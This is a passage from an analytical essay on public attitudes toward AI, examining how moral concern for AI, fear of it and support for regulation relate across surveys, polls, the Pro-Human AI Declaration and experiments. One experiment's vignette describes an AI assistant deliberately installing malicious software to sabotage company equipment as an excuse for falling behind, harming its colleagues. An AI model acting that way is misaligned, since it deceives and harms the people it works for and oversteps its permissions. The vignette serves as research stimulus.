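The public did have a general attitude to AI, since support for using it varied little between six applications, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The result held when the researchers left out inattentive respondents, so it does not just reflect people ticking the same box throughout. The students distinguished more sharply between applications. People who know little about a particular use of AI may fall back on their overall impression of the technology, but they apparently did not use that impression to decide how far the government should control it.

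The comparison between the students and the public points the same way:

| Answer | Difference on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | Students 1.04 higher |
| AI will benefit society | Students 0.82 higher |
| People should use AI | Students 1.17 higher |
| People should manage AI carefully | Students 0.28 higher |
| The government should regulate AI | No clear difference (0.02) |

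The students were far more enthusiastic about AI than the public but about as willing to have the government regulate it. They were also more liberal, which may have partly offset the effect of their enthusiasm. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about benefits, not dangers, so fear could still be a strong reason to want regulation.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* reports a similar result for Germany, based on telephone interviews with 1,506 people in June 2023. The researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which survey answers help predict which others. An algorithm chose the arrows that best fitted the data, but the researchers ruled some out in advance, such as arrows from views on AI to age or voting intention.

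In this survey, people with a favourable view of AI tended to fear it less. Based on the model, an estimated 64% of people who strongly disagreed that AI will make everyday life easier strongly feared it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. But thinking that AI will make life easier had no measurable influence on whether people wanted legal requirements for AI.

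Fear itself had almost no influence on that answer either, because about 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements. It had more influence on how strict people thought the rules should be. Among people who strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, 48% thought the European Union's planned AI rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected that fear. A question that nearly everyone answers the same way can miss differences in how much regulation people want.

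Liking AI may matter more for support for outright bans than for support for regulation. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, people with more positive emotions toward AI were less supportive of bans on sentient AI and altered humans. Wanting to ban something is close to disapproving of it, but people can be enthusiastic about AI and still want rules for it.

### How values separate liking from regulation

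Some people dislike AI and also dislike government interference. To see how broader outlooks affect opinion, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured four values:

- Individualism is the view that people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society.
- Egalitarianism is the wish for more equality between groups, such as races, sexes and classes.
- Risk aversion is a tendency to avoid risks in everyday life.
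- Techno-scepticism is discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop it.

The model explained about 20% of the variance in support for government regulation when it included direct effects of these values on people's answers, and 8% when it didn't. For support for using AI, including these effects made almost no difference (47% compared with 46%), because perceived benefit already accounted for most of the variance the model could explain.

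Individualists tended to support the use of AI, and techno-sceptics tended to oppose it. Egalitarians and risk-averse people also tended to support AI use, although they are often suspicious of new technologies. The researchers suggest that the public may see automated decisions as a way to weaken unfair hierarchies. A habit of agreeing with survey statements could also have contributed to this support.

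Other characteristics were also related to liking AI and supporting regulation in ways that a general attitude would not predict. Older and more conservative people were more hesitant about AI but less supportive of government regulation. People with analytical jobs, higher incomes and homes in cities were more favourable toward both AI and its regulation.

Conservatives were less supportive than liberals of AI in general but more supportive of its use in crime prediction and autonomous weapons. Perhaps they were judging the police and the armed forces as much as the technology.

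### Could party identity produce all three links?

Values like these differ between political parties, and people may also take their opinions from the party they support. But for party identity to produce the 2023 pattern, one party's supporters would have to show less moral concern for AI than the other's, fear it more and want more regulation. American surveys from 2021 and 2026 do not show either side doing all three:

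| | More willing to protect AI | More wary of AI | More in favour of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pattern requires | One side | The other side | The other side |
| 2021 | Liberals | Conservatives | Liberals |
| 2026 | Neither | Democrats | Democrats |

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults how far the law should protect AI that can feel pleasure and pain, assuming it exists. Liberals wanted more protection than conservatives and were more likely to think that at least some sentient AIs are persons. Among all respondents, 33% accepted or leaned toward this view of personhood.

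The political difference over personhood was small. The researchers estimated support at roughly 40% among the most liberal respondents and 27% among the most conservative. On that estimate, political views would account for less than 1% of the variance in the answers.

Views on whether sentient AI should be able to bring a lawsuit did not differ clearly by politics. Martínez and Winter suggest that compassion plays less part in that judgment. Their results for corporations support this reading and show that support for a right to sue is a poor measure of moral concern. Respondents thought corporations deserved the least protection of the nine groups in the survey, but 67% would let them sue in at least some cases.

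By 2026, even the small difference over personhood seems to have disappeared, at least when the question did not mention sentience. In a June poll reported by The Lion, 11% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans supported eventual legal rights or personhood for AI. With samples of this size, the poll could easily have missed a true gap of up to about three percentage points. The earlier survey asked people to assume that the AI could suffer, so the old difference may also persist for AI of that kind.

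The parties do differ on the speed of AI development. An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In 2021, conservatives were the more hesitant side. The questions differ, but we might also expect this change if people respond to political leaders. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, which could reassure Republicans and alarm Democrats.

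Democrats also seem keener on regulation, but the figures come from a campaign group. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two visions of AI. The first combined human control with strong privacy rights, protection for children and accountable companies, while the second combined fast progress with light rules. Among people who voted in 2024, 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's chose the first. Someone might choose it only because it protects children, so these figures probably overstate support for any particular law.

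If Democrats are more worried about AI and more in favour of regulating it, party identity could explain a little of the link between worry and support for regulation, but it cannot explain why people with more moral concern for AI are less afraid of it. If liberals are still slightly more willing to protect AI, party identity would make moral concern and fear rise together.

The party differences are also too small to explain the pattern. Like partiality, party identity would have to correlate at about 0.45 with both concern and fear to produce a correlation of even −0.2 between them. If the parties were equally large and the country split evenly on each question, the parties would have to differ by about 45 percentage points on each. The actual gap is about 25 points on AI's speed and close to zero on legal rights.

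German party politics does not seem to explain the pattern any better. In the network from *Understanding support for AI regulation*, voting intention had some influence on whether people wanted legal requirements for AI but none on whether they feared losing control of it. Voting intention cannot make the two attitudes correlate if it affects only one of them.

The paper reports that 94% of left-wing voters, 88% of right-wing voters and 84% of everyone else support legal requirements. Differences of that size account for only about 2% of the variance in people's answers. The paper attributes 13.4% of the variance to voting intention, but that figure probably describes variation in the model's predictions.

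American voters do not get clear guidance from their parties either. In the October poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling AI, and about three in ten on each side thought neither party was. Republican voters also hear opposing views from prominent figures in their party. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium because he fears losing a race with China, while Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, campaigns for curbs on AI companies.

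Age groups also combine the attitudes in ways that don't match the pattern. In the June poll, 21% of people under 30 supported eventual legal rights for AI, nearly twice the national figure. In the October poll, people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people over 60. Young adults in 2026 therefore seem to have been both more concerned for AI and more afraid of it, whereas in the 2021 AIMS data older people saw more danger.

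### Do organised camps join the three positions?

The group people identify with may be a profession or a movement rather than a political party. A movement with a written programme could teach its supporters to hold positions that would otherwise be unrelated.

The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration is such a programme. It rejects legal personhood for AI, warns of danger and demands strict regulation. Under it, nobody could develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Powerful systems would need an off-switch, and independent bodies could prohibit the most autonomous ones. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the declaration, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the American Federation of Teachers.

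Under the heading "No AI Personhood", the declaration opposes granting AI systems personhood, but it also says that "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". That rule would be unnecessary if AI systems could never deserve personhood. Someone who thinks a machine could matter morally can therefore sign the declaration because they want people to avoid building such a machine.

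At least one signatory works with people who both care about conscious AIs and fear superintelligence. Malo Bourgon signed as a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky holds both views, and the declaration fits them as well as it fits Ruth's belief that no machine can matter morally.

Other signatories have different priorities. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, added a statement supporting the "spirit" of the principles. The institute's own list of policies covers collective bargaining, training, copyright and workers' civil rights, but not AI personhood or superintelligence. In its statement, the institute also stresses the limitations of AI compared with experienced workers, which is a very different worry from the fear that AI will surpass us. Signing the declaration is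 therefore weak evidence of what someone thinks about AI's moral status, or even about which dangers are most serious.

The Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute organised in Washington on 15 September 2026, showed the same variety. Nearly 300 people attended, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders, a left-wing senator, warned that AI might escape human control and announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He hoped the United States and China would agree to a treaty pausing advanced development. Bannon, who spoke next, said "We're not doomers" and called for the removal of Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories.

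NPR found that Sanders and Bannon agree on little about how to regulate AI. Both distrust the companies that build it, but Sanders wants to cooperate with China and Bannon wants to shut China out. Neither proposal depends on whether AI systems have moral status. Opposition to AI companies seems to have brought them together more than a shared view of what humans or machines are worth.

If many people come to think of themselves as "pro-human", they may start to see opposing AI personhood and supporting safety rules as parts of the same cause. That would strengthen the links between the three attitudes. The declaration could not have produced the correlations in the 2023 AIMS data, because the institute published it in March 2026.

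There may be an opposing camp. The declaration warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, but a campaign's description of its opponents is poor evidence of what they believe about rights or regulation. People who welcome AI successors could disagree about both. Some might oppose regulation because it delays the successors' arrival, while others might demand strict rules to ensure that the successors are conscious or have goals worth achieving. Barnett comes close to this camp, but he rejects replacing people by force.

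## What could tell the explanations apart, and what have experiments found?

Even a survey that measured all three attitudes well could not show which explanation is right. Suppose it found the correlations below, which are invented but have the signs that Ruth's and Omar's views imply.

| Pair of attitudes | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Moral concern and perceived risk | −0.20 |
| Moral concern and support for regulation | −0.15 |
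| Perceived risk and support for regulation | 0.45 |

### A single factor fits exactly

One possibility is that a single disposition is the common factor behind all three attitudes. The correlation between two attitudes is then the product of their loadings, which here are their correlations with that disposition. Loadings of about −0.26 for moral concern, 0.77 for perceived risk and 0.58 for support for regulation reproduce the invented values:

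- −0.26 × 0.77 = −0.20
- −0.26 × 0.58 = −0.15
- 0.77 × 0.58 = 0.45

This perfect fit is not evidence for a common disposition, because we can nearly always choose three loadings that reproduce three correlations exactly. If the last correlation were 0.30 instead of 0.45, loadings of −0.32, 0.63 and 0.47 would fit just as well.

The fit also doesn't show whether the disposition is partiality, dislike of AI or group loyalty. The loadings are only weak evidence that it is more like fear than partiality. The disposition correlates at 0.77 with perceived risk but only −0.26 with moral concern, which partiality should affect most directly.

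### A chain fits almost as well

Another possibility is that moral concern affects support for regulation only through perceived risk. The correlation between moral concern and support for regulation would then be −0.20 × 0.45 = −0.09. In the invented survey it was −0.15, which leaves −0.06 unexplained.

In a survey the size of AIMS, that remainder would be just barely statistically significant. A researcher might therefore reject the chain, or conclude that moral concern also affects views on regulation directly. But noise in the measure of perceived risk could produce the same remainder. If that measure had a reliability of 0.6, the chain would predict −0.09 / 0.6 = −0.15, which is the observed value.

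With that much noise, the chain and the single factor are the same model. The common factor is people's real perception of risk, which the survey measures imperfectly. Its loading of 0.77 is the square root of 0.6.

Causation could also run in other directions. Fear might reduce people's moral concern for AI and separately make them want more regulation. Or someone who opposes regulation for business reasons might persuade themselves that AI is safe, and then feel freer to sympathise with it. Both explanations could produce the same correlation of −0.09, because a correlation doesn't show which attitude causes which.

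### What would a fourth measure add?

Four attitudes give six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit. Suppose the survey also measured how much people like AI, and found that liking correlated with perceived risk at −0.46. A single factor would then predict that liking correlates with support for regulation at −0.35 and with moral concern at 0.15. If the survey found 0 and 0.40 instead, one factor could not explain the answers. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found a result of this kind in 2021, a weak link between perceived benefit and support for regulation.

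Measuring partiality directly would allow a more specific test. If partiality alone made moral concern and perceived risk correlate, the correlation should disappear among people who are equally partial to humans. Researchers check this by "controlling for" partiality, which means estimating the correlation that remains after accounting for it.

Even if the correlation did disappear, partiality might not be its cause. Suppose partiality correlates at −0.5 with moral concern and at 0.4 with perceived risk. Controlling for it would then remove the whole correlation of −0.20 in each of these cases:

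- Partiality lowers moral concern and raises fear.
- Fear makes people more partial to humans, and partiality then lowers their moral concern.
- People who have little moral concern for AI come to favour humans, and favouring humans makes them see AI as a rival.

Only in the first case does partiality explain both attitudes.

The test can also err in the opposite direction and understate how much of the correlation partiality explains. If the partiality scale had a reliability of 0.7, controlling for it would remove only about two thirds of the correlation, even if partiality had produced all of it. Existing substratism scales may also partly measure doubts about whether machines can feel, so some of the correlation the test removed could be due to those doubts rather than to partiality.

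Random assignment avoids much of this difficulty. Researchers change what a random half of the participants read or do, then compare the two halves. Any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the change. Pauketat and colleagues called for such experiments after finding the risk and morality clusters.

### Changing what people believe about an AI's mind

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* comes closest to testing all three attitudes. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 US adults from Prolific. They measured moral concern for AI, perceived harm from it, and support for the three bans in the AIMS caution index. Support for these bans was their closest measure of support for regulation.

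Participants read about an invented "smart artificial assistant" named Corion, which solves problems and searches for information. The descriptions varied in one or both of two ways:

- Autonomy: in one version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze entered the room, dropped its calculations and chose to read about wind and heat. In the other, it stayed off until someone turned it on.
- Sentience: in one version, Corion felt intense pleasure from the breeze. In the other, it felt nothing.

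Everyone then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. The later questions on moral concern, harm and bans were about AI in general, not Corion.

The table shows how much each description changed the average answer, in standard deviations. The figures for the third and fourth experiments are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Corion described as | Concern for treatment | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
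|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (254 people) | Autonomous | +0.44 | +0.28 | No clear change |
| Second (256 people) | Sentient | +0.24, just short of significance | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| Third (741 people) | Autonomous | +0.22 | +0.24 | No clear change |
| Third (741 people) | Sentient | +0.41 | No clear change | −0.15 |
| Fourth (1,451 people) | Autonomous | +0.24 | +0.11 | No clear change |
| Fourth (1,451 people) | Sentient | +0.28 | No clear change | No clear change |

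Describing Corion as autonomous raised both moral concern and perceived harm in all three experiments that tested this. This is good evidence for part of the shared-premises explanation, since believing that an AI can act for itself seems to give people reason both to care about AI and to fear it. However, something else must then outweigh this effect to produce the negative correlation in the 2023 AIMS supplement.

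If half the public believed AI was like the autonomous Corion and the other half believed it was like the version that waits for instructions, the effects in the first experiment would add only about 0.03 to the correlation between moral concern and fear, and those in the fourth less than 0.01. Beliefs that people have held for years may matter more than a page about a fictional assistant, but a mild general liking or dislike of AI could still hide their effect.

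Sentience, by contrast, raised moral concern in the two larger experiments, and probably in the smaller one, but raised perceived harm only in the smaller one. The increase in moral concern fits earlier research that Ladak and colleagues review, in which people were less willing to sacrifice robots that could feel.

People may fear a sentient machine mainly because they assume it will also act for itself. This could explain the extra fear in the second experiment, where participants who read that Corion was sentient also rated it as much more autonomous, by about 1.6 standard deviations, although the description was only about sensing and feeling. When later experiments described both properties, sentience no longer had a clear effect on fear.

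In the second experiment, the description raised ratings of Corion's sentience by 63 points on a 100-point scale, but raised concern for the treatment of AI by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Partiality might explain the difference if people accepted that Corion could feel but still cared little about machines. Concern may also have risen little because Corion's pleasure is a poor reason to care about other AIs that may feel nothing. Asking how people should treat Corion itself would help separate these explanations.

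### Does fear lead to support for limits?

Describing Corion as autonomous made people somewhat more afraid of AI but did not clearly change their support for bans. This seems to contradict the idea that fear makes people want legal limits, but perceived harm and support for bans were strongly correlated in all four experiments, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58.

The experiments were too small to settle this. In the fourth, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.11 standard deviations, and perceived harm correlated with support for bans at 0.58. If fear caused the whole correlation, support for bans should have risen by about 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment with 1,451 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 standard deviations or more, so the result is compatible with fear having a strong influence on support for bans or none.

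The results for sentience are harder to interpret. Sentience raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it slightly in the third and made no clear difference in the fourth. The researchers suggest that public discussion of AI after ChatGPT's release may have changed people's reactions between the second and third experiments. They also suspected that explicitly labelling "autonomy" and "sentience" had confused people, so they removed the labels in the fourth. The decrease in the third experiment could also be due to chance, because it only just reached statistical significance.

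In earlier experiments, human-like robots and robots that outperformed people did increase both perceived threat and opposition to developing robots. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) review this work, by Ferrari, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and others, in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, an analysis of AIMS forecasts. The results may have been clearer because opposing robotics research is a more direct response to a threatening robot than supporting a ban on AI-enhanced humans.

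Some of the reaction in those robot experiments may be identity threat, since looking human does not obviously make a robot more dangerous. People who are partial to humans should feel this threat most. To test this, researchers would need to measure participants' partiality beforehand and check whether the more partial ones reacted more strongly.

People's views on policy can also change without any change in their beliefs about an AI's mind. Dreksler and colleagues asked participants to imagine that, ten years from now, they worked at a technology company and came to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. The descriptions of the project varied in whether it had safeguards. This difference accounted for about 12% of the variance in support for the project, which is large for a short survey experiment.

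### What happens when an AI does something wrong?

If seeing an AI behave badly reduces people's moral concern for AI, people who fear AI more could be less concerned for it even without partiality. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested for this effect of bad behavior in two preregistered experiments with 720 and 684 US participants.

Participants read about an assistant at work. In one version, it deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment so it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues' work suffered, and managers scolded many of them. In the other version, the assistant followed standard procedure to download software it needed. Half the participants read that the assistant was an AI, and half that it was human.

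Participants then rated the assistant's group. The groups were chatbot assistants or human assistants in the first experiment, and AIs in general or humans in general in the second. The table shows average moral concern for each group on a seven-point scale.

| Group rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Human assistants | 5.89 | 5.53 |
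| AIs in general | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Humans in general | 6.59 | 6.34 |

One AI's sabotage lowered moral concern for all AIs by 0.63 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. It also made people think AIs in general were more likely to do wrong, for example by breaking the law against an authority's instructions. That expectation rose from 2.51 to 3.61. Someone who expects AIs to behave badly has an obvious reason to fear them, although this expectation isn't the same as the AIMS measure of threat.

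This experiment therefore produced the same combination of less moral concern and more expected harm as the 2023 survey. If half the public had formed its impression of AI from the saboteur and half from the ordinary assistant, these effects would contribute about −0.08 to the correlation between the two attitudes. That is larger in size than the positive contribution from beliefs about autonomy, but well short of −0.20.

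Reasoning from shared premises does not explain the fall in moral concern very well, because sabotage is not evidence that an AI cannot suffer. People might instead think that wrongdoers deserve less respect. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants withheld sympathy from immoral people who needed help, even when the wrongdoing was unrelated to the need. People may therefore be reacting to AIs as they do to immoral humans.

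A general dislike of AI would also explain both changes. The researchers asked participants how much they liked the assistant, and got consistent results after controlling for the answers. This is weak evidence against the explanation because liking one assistant is not the same as liking AI. Participants also rated the assistant after reading about the sabotage, so the rating could be either a cause or a result of their moral judgment.

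Manoli and colleagues report that one AI's sabotage lowered moral concern for AIs in general, while one human's sabotage did not significantly lower concern for humans in general. This double standard, as they call it, would fit the partiality explanation if people excuse their own species but hold one AI's behaviour against all AIs.

However, the published figures suggest that moral concern for humans may also have fallen. The drop was 0.25 points, about three and a half times the standard error implied by the figures for those two groups. Ratings of humans varied less than ratings of AIs because most were near the top of the scale, so both falls were about 0.4 standard deviations. The paper's test probably missed the fall for humans because it combined ratings of humans with the more varied ratings of AIs.

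The double standard is clearer for expected wrongdoing, which rose by 1.10 points for AIs but only 0.10 for humans. This may not be partiality either, because people have met many humans and few AIs, so one example adds much more to what they know about AIs. Manoli and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are.

### What do warnings about AI change?

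In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues worried that continued attention to AI risk might reduce moral consideration for AI. The most direct test would be to warn some people about AI risk and then measure both fear of AI and moral concern for it, but the experiments on warnings described here tested something slightly different.

The largest study, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe reduce concern about its current harms. Its three preregistered experiments had 10,800 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its potential benefits. According to a review, *Anthropomorphism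 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the warnings raised concern about catastrophic risks without lowering concern about current harms.

The worry about moral consideration partly depends on a similar idea, that attention to one issue leaves less for another. Hoes and Gilardi's result gives some reason to doubt this idea. But caring about an AI may conflict with fearing it in a way that two fears do not, so the result doesn't rule out a loss of moral concern.

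A smaller experiment compared warnings with human-like descriptions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. Most read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, which either used phrases such as "how they think" or replaced them with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI.

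Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about losing control of AI, AI replacing human workers, safety testing, who is responsible for harm, and AI's overall effect on society. The human-like wording made little or no difference to their answers. A single session of reading the warnings changed people's views substantially.

Descriptions of an AI's mind did change attitudes in the Corion experiments, but those descriptions stated outright what Corion could do and feel. The wording in this experiment only implied that AI has a mind, and people probably read "how they think" as a figure of speech. Hou and colleagues point out that such wording could still have an effect if people see it repeatedly over months or years.

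The warnings also made people describe AI in more human-like terms when they wrote about a conversation between a person and a chatbot. If that reflects a stronger belief that AI has a mind, warnings could increase moral concern as well as fear. But a writer can describe a chatbot as scheming without thinking that people could treat it unjustly. None of the five sets of questions covered moral concern or support for regulation, so the effect on moral concern remains a conjecture.

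Support for regulation may also depend on which danger people have in mind. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that concern rises when messages describe nearer harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so independent researchers should repeat the test. If they are right, an experiment that uses only extinction warnings could underestimate how much fear affects policy views.

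### How could an experiment test partiality?

None of these experiments changed people's partiality toward humans. A researcher could try to change it by giving half the participants a short argument for special loyalty to our own species, and the other half an argument for weighing comparable interests equally. The arguments should use animals or imaginary aliens as examples, because discussing AI might also change people's beliefs about whether machines feel or pose a danger.

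After reading, participants would need to answer at least these questions:

1. If an AI could suffer exactly as a human does, how much would its suffering matter? This would check whether the text had changed partiality rather than beliefs about machines.
2. How should people treat the AI systems that exist now?
3. How likely is an AI takeover, and separately, how bad would it be? Partiality should mainly affect the second answer.
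4. Should the law require safety standards, or a pause in development?

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the texts moved partiality by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of partiality raised fear by 0.4 standard deviations. Fear would then differ by 0.12 standard deviations between the two groups, and researchers would need about 2,200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each standard deviation of fear changed support for regulation by 0.45 standard deviations, the two groups would differ in support by only about 0.05, and researchers would need nearly 11,000 participants to have the same chance of detecting it.

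Liking and group identity need separate tests. To test liking, researchers could give some people a pleasant chatbot and others an irritating one with the same abilities, then ask about moral concern for AI, its dangers and regulation. To test group identity, they could tell people that a party's leaders hold a certain position on AI. If group identity is the cause, the party's loyal supporters should move toward that position, and people who don't identify with the party should move much less.

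An experiment can show that something changes attitudes without showing that it explains why people differ. For example, a chatbot's politeness might affect how dangerous it seems, but it would explain little of the correlation if nearly everyone uses equally polite chatbots. Researchers would still need surveys to measure how much people differ in partiality, liking and beliefs about AI.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies. "Untested" means none of the experiments described above tested it.

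| Change | Partiality | Shared premises | General attitude to AI | Group identity | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI seems more autonomous | Fear may rise; concern does not | Concern and fear rise | Concern and fear move in opposite directions, if at all | No change | Tested: concern and fear rose; support for bans did not clearly change |
| An AI seems able to feel | Little change | Concern rises; fear changes little | Concern and fear move in opposite directions, if at all | No change | Tested: concern rose; fear rose in one experiment out of three |
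| An AI does wrong | Concern falls more for AIs than for humans after the same act | Fear rises; concern does not change | Fear rises; concern falls | No change | Partly tested: concern fell and expected wrongdoing rose; regulation untested |
| People read warnings about AI | Fear rises; concern does not change | Fear and support for regulation rise; concern does not change | Fear and support for regulation rise; concern falls | Depends on who gives the warning | Partly tested: fear rose; moral concern and regulation untested |
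| People become more partial to humans | Concern falls; fear and support for regulation rise | A takeover seems worse but no more likely | No change in fear or regulation | No change in fear or regulation | Untested |
| People come to like AI more, with the same beliefs about it | No change | No change | Concern rises; fear and support for regulation fall | No change | Untested |
| A person's group adopts a position on AI | No change | No change | No change | Members move toward the position | Untested |
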